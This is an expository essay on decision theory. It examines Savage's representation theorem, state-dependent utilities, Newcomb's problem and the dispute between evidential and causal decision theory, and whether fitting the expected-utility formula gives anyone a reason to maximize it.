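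Molnar considers the extra acts harmless, since adding them doesn't force the agent to change any of her preferences among the real ones. Schmeidler and Wakker add that she need not rank them one by one. Their example is a market vendor deciding whether to order 50 portions of ice cream, which will earn him $50 in good weather and lose him $50 in bad. If he is convinced that he could in principle rank all the imaginary acts consistently with the postulates, he can estimate the probability of good weather and his utilities directly, and then apply the rule.

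These replies may be enough for someone who already wants to use the rule, but they weaken the claim that preferences determine credences. If the man breaks the egg into the saucer, an observer who knows his utilities learns only that p is between 1/7 and 3/4. A single number for p has to come from his preferences about other acts. If he merely fills in those preferences to satisfy the postulates, he could fill them in differently and get a different number.

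Some of the missing acts are sensible, such as a dollar bet on the egg. Gaifman and Liu prove that the theory needs far fewer of the others. For acts with finitely many outcomes, it needs only two constant acts that the agent does not rank equally, such as receiving a dollar and receiving nothing. It still allows her to combine any two acts, for example using the bowl if the egg is good and throwing the egg away if it is rotten. The man can't do this without knowing which kind of egg he has, but both outcomes are at least possible in the states where they occur. This seems to meet most of the objection.

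Jeffrey avoided impossible acts. In his theory, the agent ranks only propositions that she thinks might be true, including propositions about what she does. The drawback is that the same preferences may fit two probability functions that disagree even about which of two propositions is more likely. Joyce accepts this because he thinks we should not expect reasonable conditions on preferences to settle what a person believes.

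### When a prize is worth more in one state than in another

Savage's unique probabilities also depend on the assumption that a prize has the same utility whichever state occurs. Suppose Jones can win a convertible, a bicycle or nothing, and is indifferent between a ticket that gives him the convertible if the summer is hot and one that gives it to him if the summer is cool. By Savage's definition, he thinks a hot summer and a cool one equally likely. But he would also be indifferent if he thought a hot summer half as likely as a cool one and got twice as much utility from either prize in the heat.

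| | Hot summer | Cool summer |
|---|---|---|
| First description: probability | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Utility of convertible, bicycle, nothing | 1, 0.4, 0 | 1, 0.4, 0 |
| Second description: probability | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Utility of convertible, bicycle, nothing | 1.5, 0.6, 0 | 0.75, 0.3, 0 |

The second description multiplies all the utilities by 1.5 in a hot summer and by 0.75 in a cool one. Now take a ticket that brings the bicycle if the summer is hot and the convertible if it is cool:

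- first description: (1/2 × 0.4) + (1/2 × 1) = 0.7
- second description: (1/3 × 0.6) + (2/3 × 0.75) = 0.7

The two descriptions agree about every other ticket as well, because 1/3 × 1.5 and 2/3 × 0.75 both equal 1/2. So Jones's choices can't show which one is true of him. P3 doesn't help, since it requires only that he rank the prizes in the same order in both summers, and he does. Savage's theorem gives a unique answer because it is restricted to utility functions that stay the same in every state. In many real decisions, utility varies with the state. Schmeidler and Wakker mention a family's income, whose value to the family may depend on whether its head is alive.

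Savage could repeat his answer about the tennis racket and say that the outcome is driving with the roof down in the heat, rather than the convertible itself, and that the value of this outcome need not vary with the state. But no act could produce that outcome in a cool summer, so this answer reintroduces impossible acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this as a tension within the theory, since the more fully a theorist describes outcomes to make P3 plausible, the more impossible acts the agent has to rank. The economist Edi Karni instead developed expected utility theory without assuming that an outcome has the same value in every state.

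A constructivist can give a simpler reply by following Savage, who asked readers to judge his concept of probability by what it contributes to decision theory, not by how well it analyses ordinary usage. By that standard, the two descriptions of Jones are equally good, because both always lead to the same choice of ticket. This reply is good enough for testing whether his preferences are consistent. It won't satisfy a neighbour who wants to know whether Jones would put the probability of a hot summer at 1/3 or 1/2. Nor will it satisfy a realist who thinks Jones should act on his actual credences, because the number the theorem attributes to him may not be one of them.

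### Small worlds

Taken to its limit, Savage's framework reduces all of a person's choices to a single decision about how to live. She would list every possible history of the world and every possible plan for the rest of her life, and choose one plan now. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous", and pointed out that nobody can even plan a picnic or play chess that way. People have to consider only what he called a small world, with a few states and a few acts. He could give no general rules for choosing a small world and thought it a matter of judgement and experience. The economist Ken Binmore has stressed that Savage meant his theory for small worlds only.

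Jones and his convertible come from Savage's discussion of this problem. In a small world, "getting the convertible" looks like a definite outcome, but in the larger world its value depends on whether Jones gets the long, warm vacation he hopes for, whether illness in the family leaves him short of money, and whether prices rise. The outcomes of a small world are therefore really acts whose own results are uncertain.

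Savage asked whether a small world could satisfy all seven postulates and still give the wrong probabilities, and he proved that it could. If B is an event, the probability that comes out of the small world is

(probability of B in the larger world) × (average advantage of the better prize if B occurs) ÷ (average advantage of the better prize overall).

For Jones, the better prize is the convertible and the worse one is nothing. If his credence in a hot summer is 1/3 and the second description of his utilities is correct, the result is 1/3 × 1.5 ÷ 1 = 1/2. An analyst who treated the convertible as a fixed outcome would wrongly attribute a credence of 1/2 to him, and could not detect the mistake from any violation of the postulates.

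The small world gives the right probabilities if the advantage of one prize over another is, on average, the same whichever event occurs. This is a safe assumption for numbers drawn from a drum, because the draw doesn't affect what a car or a thousand dollars is worth. For other events, Savage found no way to check it "without taking the grand world much too seriously". He thought the danger of being misled was remote, but admitted that the lack of a usable test was a reason for caution.

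People also seldom face decisions already divided into states and outcomes. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, begin instead with instructions that a person might give in her own words, such as "buy 100 shares if the noon price is below $600, and otherwise buy none." They prove that if her preferences among such instructions satisfy certain axioms, a theorist can derive states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities from those preferences. The theorist therefore does not have to impose a small world on her.

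But other sets of states and outcomes may fit her preferences equally well, which creates a problem for testing consistency. Blume and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Grabiszewski for problems with finitely many states and outcomes. If an agent's preferences are complete and transitive and meet one further condition, the problem can always be described so that she maximizes expected utility. Someone who accuses her of violating P2 must therefore first show that she sees the same states and outcomes as he does.

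### Where the credences come from

Even when everyone agrees on the states, the postulates allow different credences. Savage discusses an urn that contains two balls, each either black or white. Someone who treats the three possible contents (two white, two black, one of each) as equally likely gives a credence of 1/3 to one of each. Someone else imagines drawing the balls in turn and treats the four possible sequences as equally likely, which gives 1/2. Savage declined to decide between them, and both can satisfy all seven postulates. He believed that two people with the same tastes and information could reasonably act differently.

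The economists Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler have objected that Savage's theorem does not explain where reasonable beliefs come from. The theorem is also hard to use for forming beliefs. A person unsure what credence to have about the urn could consult her preferences among bets on it, but she will learn nothing if her uncertainty about the urn leaves her undecided about the bets. Hammond, in *Rationality in Economics*, makes a similar complaint about normative decision theory in general, where he thinks rationality "has become little more than a structural consistency criterion" and needs something more.

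The postulates also require more precision than most people have. They imply that Savage could work out his credence that the next president would be a Democrat to any number of decimal places, but he admitted he could do so only roughly. In a note to the 1972 edition, he mentioned the tempting idea of replacing the single probability function with a set of them.

Savage doubted that reasoning alone could ever produce complete agreement, and put the burden of proof on those who thought it could. He also showed how experience can bring a person close to certainty. Suppose the two people in the urn example draw a ball and put it back ten times, and get white every time. If the urn holds one ball of each colour, the chance of this is 1 in 1,024. By the rules of probability, the person whose credence in one of each started at 1/3 now has a credence of 1/1,025, and the person who started at 1/2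 has a credence of 1/513, so each is almost sure that both balls are white.

A third person who began with a credence of 0 in two white balls would still have had a credence of 0 after the draws, and the postulates allow that starting credence. The draws also do not help someone who has to bet on the urn before the first draw.

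## Cases where theories that all maximize expected utility disagree

Two people may bet differently on Savage's urn because their credences differ. But even people who share all their credences and utilities can follow the expected utility rule and choose differently. The rule weights each outcome by its probability given an act, and theorists disagree about what "given an act" means.

### Newcomb's problem

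The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known example, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the closed box alone or take both. A predictor has already guessed what she will do, and he put the million in the closed box only if he expected her to leave the other one. In the version discussed in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the predictor has been right 99% of the time. The agent knows all this, and we can suppose that her utilities equal the dollar amounts.

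| | The closed box is full | The closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory treats the agent's choice as evidence about what the predictor did. If she takes only the closed box, he has probably foreseen it, and the box is 99% likely to be full. If she takes both, it is only 1% likely to be full. The expected utilities are:

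- closed box only: (0.99 × 1,000,000) + (0.01 × 0) = 990,000
- both boxes: (0.01 × 1,001,000) + (0.99 × 1,000) = 11,000

So she should take only the closed box. The advice would be the same for any predictor who is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Causal decision theory counts only what her choice can bring about, and it can't change what is already in the box. Let x be her credence that the box is full. This credence applies to both acts:

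- closed box only: 1,000,000x
- both boxes: 1,001,000x + 1,000(1 − x) = 1,000,000x + 1,000

Taking both boxes is better by 1,000 whatever x is.

Both theorists have calculated an expected utility from the same table. They also agree that the choice has no effect on the prediction, and that people who take one box usually leave much richer. Evidential theorists think this last fact shows that taking one box is rational. Causal theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that anyone who takes one box and finds a million dollars could have had another thousand by taking both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a causal theorist can recommend developing a disposition to take one box before facing the problem, and still hold that taking one box is irrational.

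Less fanciful cases have the same structure. Suppose that smoking did not cause cancer, but that a lesion caused both cancer and a love of smoking. An agent would gain 1,000 units of utility from smoking and 1,000,000 from not dying of cancer. Smoking gives her the 1,000 whether or not she has the lesion, so under causal decision theory she should smoke. Under evidential decision theory, she should abstain if smoking would raise her credence that she will die of cancer by more than a tenth of a percentage point. That looks like bad advice, since abstaining would deprive her of a pleasure and do nothing for her health.

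Ellery Eells defended the evidential theory against such cases. If the agent notices that she craves a cigarette, she already has whatever evidence about the lesion her choice could have given her. Smoking is no further evidence of cancer, so the evidential theory also lets her smoke. Similar reasoning about her own beliefs and desires would lead her to take both boxes. But this defense works only for people who know their own beliefs and desires well enough, and David Lewis objected that a decision theory should also give good advice to those who don't.

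### Two ways of supposing an act

Some states depend on acts. The encyclopedia describes a student who reasons that he shouldn't study because the effort is wasted if he is going to pass and also if he is going to fail. He overlooks that studying makes him more likely to pass. To allow for this, we can write the expected utility of an act A as the sum, over all outcomes o, of P_A(o) × u(o), where P_A(o) is the probability of o given A.

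Evidential theorists use the ordinary conditional probability, P(A and o) ÷ P(A). Nozick presented his problem as a conflict between maximizing expected utility, calculated this way, and the principle against choosing an act that is worse in every state. In a 1972 letter to Lewis, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed using the probability that o would result if the agent did A. Taking both boxes then also maximizes expected utility, so the conflict disappears. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal in 1978. Lewis and Brian Skyrms later built the causal information into the states instead, but taking both boxes still maximizes expected utility under their formulas.

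For the student, both probabilities of passing rise if he studies. The two probabilities can differ even in a simple choice. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an agent who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we learn that she took the $1 bill, we will suspect that she had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who was buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she were to take it as things stand, she would probably be $99 worse off. An evidential theorist supposes an act as if we had learned that it happened, while a causal theorist supposes it as a change to the situation.

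### How Savage's table hides the disagreement

Savage's formula gives each state a single probability, whichever act the agent chooses, so she needs states that don't depend on her acts. A smoker deciding whether to quit can't use the length of his life as the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he would have to use something like his body's propensity to react to smoking.

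In Newcomb's problem, the agent can ask either whether the closed box is full, as in the table above, or whether the prediction is right.

| | The prediction is right | The prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

If she gives "right" a credence of 0.99 and applies Savage's formula to this table, she gets 990,000 for taking only the closed box and 11,000 for taking both. Applied to the earlier table, the same formula favors taking both by 1,000. So Savage's formula supports either choice, depending on how she labels the columns.

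Each table meets the requirement of independence in one sense. The prediction is 99% likely to be right whichever option she chooses, so her choice is no evidence about whether it is right, but it does help to make it right or wrong. Her choice can't affect what is in the closed box, but it is strong evidence about the contents. Savage's postulates do not determine which sense matters. If the states are "full" and "empty", a person who takes only the closed box violates the postulates, because she prefers an act that is worse in every state. If the states are "right" and "wrong", she need not violate any of them.

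Savage wanted to derive a person's beliefs from her preferences. Yet to apply P2 sensibly, a theorist must already know some of her beliefs, namely which states she considers independent of her acts. When Gibbard used Savage's theorem as a basis for causal decision theory, he made the assumption of independence explicit by requiring the agent to be certain that the states would be the same whatever she did.

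### Jeffrey's formula and its axioms

Richard Jeffrey removed the need for independent states in 1965. Acts, states and outcomes are all propositions in his theory, and the agent ranks them by how much she would welcome the news that they were true. Let p₁, …, pₙ be all the different ways in which a proposition p could be true, no two of which can hold together. The desirability of p is

Des(p) = P(p₁ | p) × Des(p₁) + … + P(pₙ | p) × Des(pₙ),

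where P(p₁ | p) is the probability of p₁ given p. For "I take only the closed box", this gives 990,000 whether the agent divides the possibilities into full and empty or into right and wrong.

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this formula. It requires preferences to be complete, transitive and continuous, and, much like Savage's P6, it assumes that any proposition can be divided further. It also has two less familiar axioms:

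- **Averaging** requires that if two propositions can't both be true, the news that one or the other is true ranks between them. For instance, the news that Jones has won either the convertible or the bicycle can't be better than news of the convertible or worse than news of the bicycle. If he ranks the two prizes equally, he must rank the mixed news equally too.
- **Impartiality** concerns two propositions, p and q, that can't both be true and that the agent ranks equally. Suppose she is also indifferent between "p or r" and "q or r", where r is some better possibility that excludes both. This suggests that she considers p and q equally likely, because the less likely one would leave a greater chance of r. The axiom requires her to remain indifferent if any other possibility, better or worse, replaces r.

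Jeffrey wrote that the Impartiality axiom "is there because we need it". He justified it by the plausibility of the result derived from it, and did not claim that it was obvious.

In Jeffrey's theory, the same preferences can fit different credences. Suppose a woman is waiting to hear whether she got a job, and the only other uncertainties are coin tosses that don't matter to her. The following descriptions give the same ranking of all the news she could receive.

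| | She gets the job | She does not |
|---|---|---|
| First description: probability | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Desirability | 1 | −1 |
| Second description: probability | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Desirability | 2/3 | −2 |

In the first description, she thinks she is equally likely to get the job or miss it, and she cares equally about both results. In the second, she is fairly confident of getting the job but would be much more upset to miss it. The average desirability is 0 in both. Take the news that she either missed the job or got it and a certain coin landed heads. Its desirability is −1/3 in the first description and −0.4 in the second, but it ranks the same in her preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that this may be a main reason economists have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory, since they wanted preferences to reveal beliefs.

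Jeffrey's formula also needs probabilities for the agent's own acts. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi object that someone who is freely deciding what to do should not be estimating how likely she is to do it. Another difficulty is that once she is certain she will take both boxes, taking one has probability 0, and calculating probabilities conditional on it requires dividing by 0. She then can't even say that taking one box would have been better news. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, recommends solving this with a kind of conditional probability that is defined even when the condition has probability 0.

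### Joyce's theorem

Until then, evidential decision theory had seemed to have the better foundation because it had Bolker's theorem. Joyce found the existing theorems for causal decision theory unsatisfactory. Gibbard's relied on Savage's constant acts, and the philosopher Brad Armendt had used a theorem by Peter Fishburn that requires acts powerful enough to offset any event. One such act would have to make the agent indifferent between an asteroid destroying all life in the next five minutes and a thousand years of peace and happiness.

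Joyce's theorem starts from two rankings instead of one. The agent ranks propositions both by how likely they are and by how much she wants them to be true, in each case on some supposition. She might judge, for example, that the closed box is more likely to be full supposing she takes one box than supposing she takes both. The main axioms are:

- If she supposes something she is already certain of, none of her beliefs or preferences change.
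- If she supposes C, she treats C as certain.
- On any one supposition, her beliefs obey the laws of probability and her preferences obey the Bolker–Jeffrey axioms.
- A supposition may change how likely she thinks a fully described outcome is, but not how much she values it.
- Her comparisons across different suppositions are complete and transitive, and her preferences fit her judgements of likelihood.

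Together with some technical conditions, these imply that the value of an act A is the sum, over all fully described outcomes w, of

P(w, supposing A) × u(w).

Joyce gets probabilities and utilities as unique as Savage's, because his theorem's input includes judgements of likelihood. The woman waiting for news can say whether she thinks she is more likely than not to get the job, which rules out at least one of the two descriptions.

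A theorist gets evidential decision theory by adding a condition that makes "supposing A" work like learning A, and causal decision theory by adding conditions that make "supposing A" express the agent's beliefs about what A would cause. Joyce concludes that the two theories differ over "the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated", not over value.

Yudkowsky and Soares state that their functional decision theory is also an expected utility theory, and they claim that Joyce's theorem applies to it. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who follows this theory considers what would happen if her decision procedure produced a different result. An accurate prediction of that result would change too, so she takes only the closed box.

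The theorem can't justify choosing the evidential theory over the causal theory, or the reverse, because a person who takes one box and a person who takes both can each satisfy all the shared axioms. It does give each theory a foundation. Joyce holds that a representation theorem shows what the instruction to maximize expected utility requires of an agent's particular beliefs and desires, and that no decision theory is complete without one. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, deny that such theorems can provide foundations, either by characterizing credences and utilities or by justifying the rule of maximizing expected utility.

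A reason to prefer one kind of supposition has to come from elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two recent results that favour the causal theory. Andrew Bacon showed in 2022 that only this theory maximizes the expectation of an act's actual value, and Nielsen showed in 2024 that only this theory respects the value of information. These results persuade only people who already think a decision theory should have these features. For example, an evidential theorist can deny Bacon's assumption that the expectation of actual value is the basic quantity that guides action.

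### Three questions for a decision theory

A full decision theory has to answer three questions:

- How good is a gamble, given its possible outcomes and their probabilities?
- Which gamble does an act amount to?
- How should choices made at different times fit together?

Of the three questions, the expected utility formula settles only how good a gamble is. The other two don't arise in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, because it starts from lotteries.

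How someone weighs risk can vary separately from how she supposes acts. The anxious walker, who treated a 70% chance as if it were 49%, doesn't maximize expected utility, because she squares the probability of doing better than the worst outcome. She still faces the same disagreement as people who do maximize it. If she supposes acts as an evidential theorist does, she values taking only the closed box at 0.99² × 1,000,000 = 980,100. Taking both gives her a certain 1,000 and a 1% chance of another million, which she values at 1,000 + 0.01² × 1,000,000 = 1,100, so she takes only the closed box. If she supposes acts as a causal theorist does, she values the closed box alone at 1,000,000x² and both boxes at 1,000,000x² + 1,000, where x is her probability that the closed box holds the million, so she takes both.

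A causal decision theorist who hears of Newcomb's problem before the predictor makes his guess would pay up to $979,000 to bind herself to taking only the closed box, because binding herself would affect the guess. Once the boxes are filled, she would want to be released. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against the causal theory because they doubt that a correct theory would advise people to stop following it. They report that Joyce and some other causal theorists accept the change of mind as rational. The agent maximizes causal expected utility both when she pays to be bound and when she wants to be released, so the formula can't determine which decision should prevail.

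## Whether being describable as a maximizer is a reason to maximize

Evidential and causal theorists disagree about which probabilities to use, but both of them average utilities. The usual argument for averaging at all starts from the axioms:

1. A rational person's preferences satisfy the axioms.
2. If a person's preferences satisfy the axioms, some set of credences and utilities describes her as maximizing expected utility.
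3. So some set of credences and utilities describes every rational person as maximizing expected utility.
4. So a rational person maximizes expected utility.

Suppose reason does require the axioms. The representation theorem then proves the second step, and the third follows. The fourth doesn't, because a description can fit something without being true of it. Meacham and Weisberg point out that someone could describe a bank's cash machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic. They also imagine a man with a glass of malt whisky. Given what he believes and wants, drinking it has the highest expected utility, but he prefers to pour it down the sink, and does. If some puritanical maximizer could have all the same preferences, he has done everything the first three steps require.

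Ramsey wanted to measure beliefs and values, so, as Buchak notes, he could simply assume that people's preferences meet his conditions. In *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, Bradley (2004) complains that decision theorists have seldom distinguished this kind of measurement from justifying their claims about rational belief and desire. Someone who only wants to measure a person's beliefs and values can take for granted that she acts on them, but someone who wants to justify maximizing expected utility can't, because that rule is a claim about how she ought to act on them.

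### A woman considering divorce

Peterson's complaint would stand even if the fourth step followed. He illustrates it with a woman who is considering a divorce and hopes that decision theory will help. The theory assumes that she has already ranked her acts, including leaving and staying. If she has, she doesn't need the advice, and if she hasn't, her preferences are incomplete and the theorem doesn't yet apply to her. Peterson calls this approach *ex post* because the theorist works out the utilities only after the agent has ranked her acts.

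Putting numbers on the case can hide the difficulty. Suppose an analyst assigns a utility of 10 to a contented life after the divorce, 0 to a lonely one, and 6 to her present marriage. She thinks a divorce is as likely to leave her contented as lonely, so divorce has an expected utility of 5 and she should stay. But by von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, the 6 means only that she is indifferent between her marriage and a divorce with a 60% chance of leaving her contented. To supply that figure, she would have to make a choice much like the one she came to ask about.

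A defender can reply that the person choosing may be sure about the 60% case but undecided about the real one, in which case the axioms would help her by extending her incomplete preferences. But she presumably wants to base her choice on how much each outcome matters to her, and on this approach the analyst has to infer that from what she would choose.

### When a person's choices don't fit her beliefs

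Realists think a person has beliefs and values apart from her choices. If they are right, a description can fit all her choices and still be wrong about what she believes. Suppose a walker assigns 10 to staying dry with her hands free, 7 to carrying an umbrella and 0 to getting wet. She has heard the forecast and is 80% sure of rain, but every choice she makes fits a credence of 10%. She would rather bet on drawing a heart from a pack of cards, which has a 25% chance, than on rain, and she leaves her umbrella at home. Leaving it has an expected utility of 9 at a credence of 10% but only 2 at her actual credence, while taking it has 7 either way.

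She hasn't broken any axiom, because her preferences are exactly those of a person who thinks rain unlikely and acts accordingly, and that person satisfies all of Savage's postulates. Her belief isn't at fault either, since she didn't ignore the forecast. Her mistake is that her choice doesn't match her belief, and no axiom requires the two to match.

Meacham and Weisberg give a more extreme case. Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility until a blow on the head gives him all the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler in danger and is almost certain that a particular plan would endanger her, yet he prefers the plan that keeps her safe. The theorem still assigns him his old beliefs and desires.

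Meacham and Weisberg anticipate the objection that no mind could be in such a state, perhaps because a law of psychology rules it out, or because part of what "belief" and "desire" mean is that they show up in preferences. They answer that this objection adds a premise. The argument was supposed to rest only on the axioms and a theorem, and it now also depends on a claim about how minds work.

The mismatch can also arise without a blow on the head, in an ordinary person whose values depend on the weather. Jones thought a hot summer half as likely as a cool one but would get twice as much from a convertible in the heat, so Savage's method assigned him a credence of 1/2. Buchak concludes more generally that, for a realist, maximizing the expectation of *some* utility function doesn't guarantee that a person has maximized the expectation of her own.

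### Other formulas for the same preferences

So far the description has used the right formula with the wrong numbers. But the formula itself is also open to choice.

Suppose a woman assigns three outcomes the values 1, 4 and 16, according to how much each matters to her. She ranks gambles by their geometric mean, raising each value to the power of its probability and multiplying the results. An even chance of 1 or 16 is then worth 4 to her, because the square root of 1 × 16 is 4. Her preferences satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so by their theorem, she can be described as maximizing expected utility, with utilities of 0, 2 and 4. These are the base-2 logarithms of her values, and averaging logarithms gives the same ranking as taking the geometric mean.

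| | Geometric mean of her values | Average of the fitted utilities | Average of her values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for certain | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Even chance of 1 or 16 | 4 | 2 | 8.5 |
| 40% chance of 16, otherwise 1 | 3.03 | 1.6 | 7 |

The geometric mean of her values ranks the three options in the same order as the average of the fitted utilities. The average of her values gives a very different order, with the certain 4 last. So the theorem shows that she maximizes an average, but it is not an average of how much the outcomes matter to her. If fitting a formula were a reason to follow it, she would have as much reason to maximize the geometric mean of her values as the average of the fitted utilities, and no reason to maximize the average of her values.

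The philosopher Lyle Zynda made a similar point about beliefs in 2000. We can multiply each of the walker's credences by 9 and add 1, so that her beliefs run from 1 to 10 instead of 0 to 1. Her 80% credence in rain becomes 8.2, and her 20% credence in dry weather becomes 2.8. We then compensate by changing the rule to subtract 1 from each belief before multiplying it by the utility.

- leaving the umbrella: (7.2 × 0) + (1.8 × 10) = 18
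- taking the umbrella: (7.2 × 7) + (1.8 × 7) = 63

Each score is nine times the original one, so the ranking of acts stays the same. But the new beliefs violate the laws of probability. Her belief that it will either rain or stay dry gets a 10, because she is certain of it, while her separate beliefs that it will rain and that it will stay dry add up to 11. Philosophers have also used the theorems to argue that a rational person's credences must obey those laws, but Zynda's example suggests that someone could meet every axiom on preferences with beliefs that don't.

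The computer scientists Francis Chu and Joseph Halpern went further. They let beliefs and utilities be objects of any kind, not only numbers, and let other operations replace multiplication and addition. They then proved that every preference relation, even that of a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fits some generalized expected utility. Roughly, the theorist can let the "expected utility" of an act be a list of what the act brings in each event, and then compare the lists the same way the agent compares the acts.

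A person with circular preferences can also be described as maximizing something, but nobody would call her rational for that reason. Being describable as a maximizer therefore does not by itself show that someone is rational. The axioms limit what is maximized to an ordinary average of numbers, so any authority the description has must come from the axioms.

### Trying to close the gap

The argument needs a premise connecting the fitted numbers to the person's actual attitudes. Meacham and Weisberg follow the philosopher David Christensen in calling it Representation Accuracy. According to this premise, if a person's preferences fit the expected utility formula with a unique set of credences and utilities, she has those credences and utilities. The premise makes the argument valid, and if it is true, neither the walker nor the changed Holmes could exist. Meacham and Weisberg argue that it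 is either unsupported or empty, depending on how its defender understands it.

As a claim about psychology, the premise concerns people whose preferences satisfy all the axioms. Real people's preferences don't, so nobody has evidence about how such people would think. They might arrive at their preferences in several ways. Some might have credences that obey the laws of probability but combine them with their values by a rule other than maximizing expected utility, and others might have no numerical beliefs at all. Meacham and Weisberg compare the premise to the claim that if human beings were perfect utilitarians, they would have no bodily desires. Perhaps they would have none, but they might instead have a very strong will, or feel a close friendship with every creature that can suffer. It would be foolish to base a moral psychology on a guess about which of these is true.

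A more cautious defender could say that real people roughly satisfy the axioms and that the fitted numbers are roughly right. Meacham and Weisberg reply that psychologists have equally abstract theories that predict people's choices better than expected utility does. They add that the rough truths that survive, such as that people stake more on what they are more confident of, were already common knowledge.

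Ordinary behaviour also counts against a close connection between beliefs and choices. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would leave the room rather than brush one off the desk. Many will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, though the trip and the saving are the same. A theorist can answer that these shoppers enjoy a proportionally bigger bargain. But if he counts every impulse, bias and habit as part of a person's utility, utility becomes "just the residue of preference once belief is factored out", and nobody can fail to maximize it.

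The defender could instead make Representation Accuracy true by definition. "Credence" and "utility" would then mean whatever numbers the theorem produces, and the walker would have a credence of 10% in rain regardless of what she tells her friends. This makes the argument valid, but its conclusion no longer guides anyone, since only people who already follow the rule have such numbers. The defender would also have to explain why these quantities should matter to people who wanted to know how to act on their beliefs and desires.

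Meacham and Weisberg also consider the weaker claim that people ought to act *as if* they were maximizing expected utility. They answer that this only restates the first step of the argument, since acting as if one maximizes is the same as having preferences that satisfy the axioms. They are right that the restatement adds no justification. The theorem can still be useful to someone who accepts the axioms, because comparing two averages is easier than checking a long list of preferences for violations. Buchak notes that it also allows people who disagree about the rule to argue about the axioms instead.

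Christensen himself tried a different repair, accepting that a person's credences can differ from the fitted ones but adding a norm against it. The norm, which he called Informed Preference, requires someone who is more confident of one event than of another to prefer a bet on the first, if both bets offer the same prize and she wants it. The walker who is 80% sure of rain violates this norm, since her choices would lead her to bet on dry weather.

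But Informed Preference concerns only the order of a person's credences. Another walker might hate umbrellas and assign a utility of only 3 to carrying one. She is 80% sure of rain but chooses as if she were 60% sure. She satisfies Informed Preference because she would still rather bet on rain than on dry weather. At 60%, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 4, against 3 for taking it, so she leaves it. At her real credence of 80%, leaving it has an expected utility of 2, so she should have taken it.

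Christensen wanted to show that credences should obey the laws of probability, not to defend the rule for choosing, but Meacham and Weisberg find the same weakness in his argument. They give a function that turns credences of 0, 0.5 and 0.8 into −1, 0 and 3, and certainty into infinity. The function preserves the order of the credences, so a person with these strange credences could satisfy Informed Preference as well as anyone.

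A defender might strengthen the norm by requiring that the risks a person accepts match the size of her credences as well as their order. The second walker would violate this stronger norm. But this norm is very close to the expected utility rule, which the argument was supposed to prove.

### If the numbers only summarize preferences

Constructivists deny that there is any gap to close. They can ask what makes it true that the walker is 80% sure of rain if she turns down every bet that an 80% credence would recommend and dresses for sunshine every morning. She says she is 80% sure, but after a year of this her friends might reasonably stop believing her. Even a sincere person can't tell by introspection whether her credence is 0.80 or 0.79, but her preferences among bets can in principle settle it. Buchak makes a similar point about utility, arguing that von Neumann and Morgenstern's method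 lets someone apply the rule even if her own utility function is hidden from her.

On this view, the original argument is sound if the axioms are. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents a version that begins by measuring or defining utility from the agent's preferences between outcomes and lotteries. If utility is defined that way and the agent always chooses an option she most prefers, the rule follows from the axioms. The woman who uses geometric means isn't a problem either, because her only utilities are 0, 2 and 4.

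The drawback is that the rule then demands only consistency. A constructivist can't tell the whisky drinker that he acted against his own desires, or criticize the walker for leaving her umbrella. He also has to give up everyday explanations, such as that a woman bet on the Broncos because she was confident they would win. If her confidence only summarizes her preferences between bets, including this one, it can't also have led her to make the bet.

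Beliefs also do more than guide choices. Christensen stresses that they can cause anger and fear, and that these emotions can in turn cause beliefs or interfere with their effect on action. Perception and memory affect beliefs too. These other connections seem to be the best answer to the question about the walker. If she is astonished by a dry afternoon, and worries all morning about her washing on the line, her friends have evidence, apart from her bets, of how strongly she expected rain. That evidence can easily distinguish 80% from 10%, though not from 79%.

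A position in between is possible. Buchak separates the question of whether preferences define utilities from the question of whether utilities are real states of mind. *Formalists* think that preferences define utilities and that utilities correspond to nothing in the mind. *Functionalists* think that utilities are real, but that a state of mind counts as a desire of a certain strength at least partly because of its role in the person's preferences. David Lewis held a related view about interpreting other people. We work out what someone believes and wants by assuming that she mostly acts to get what she wants, given what she believes, and he thought this assumption was close to true by definition.

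The word "mostly" allows her to fail. Buchak imagines a person who usually takes an umbrella when the forecast gives at least a 50% chance of rain, but once leaves it behind when she thinks rain is almost certain. The sensible interpretation is that she has one stable set of beliefs and desires, and that leaving the umbrella was a lapse. So a functionalist, unlike a formalist, can say she should have taken it.

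He can't get this criticism from the theorem, though. The theorem assigns numbers only to someone whose preferences satisfy all the axioms, and this person's don't. The functionalist has to choose the interpretation that makes the best overall sense of her, and two interpreters may choose differently. The view also doesn't help with the walker whose choices *all* fit 10%. On a strict version, she can't really be 80% sure of rain, but she can be on a looser version that also counts her surprise and worries. The functionalist then faces the same gap as the realist.

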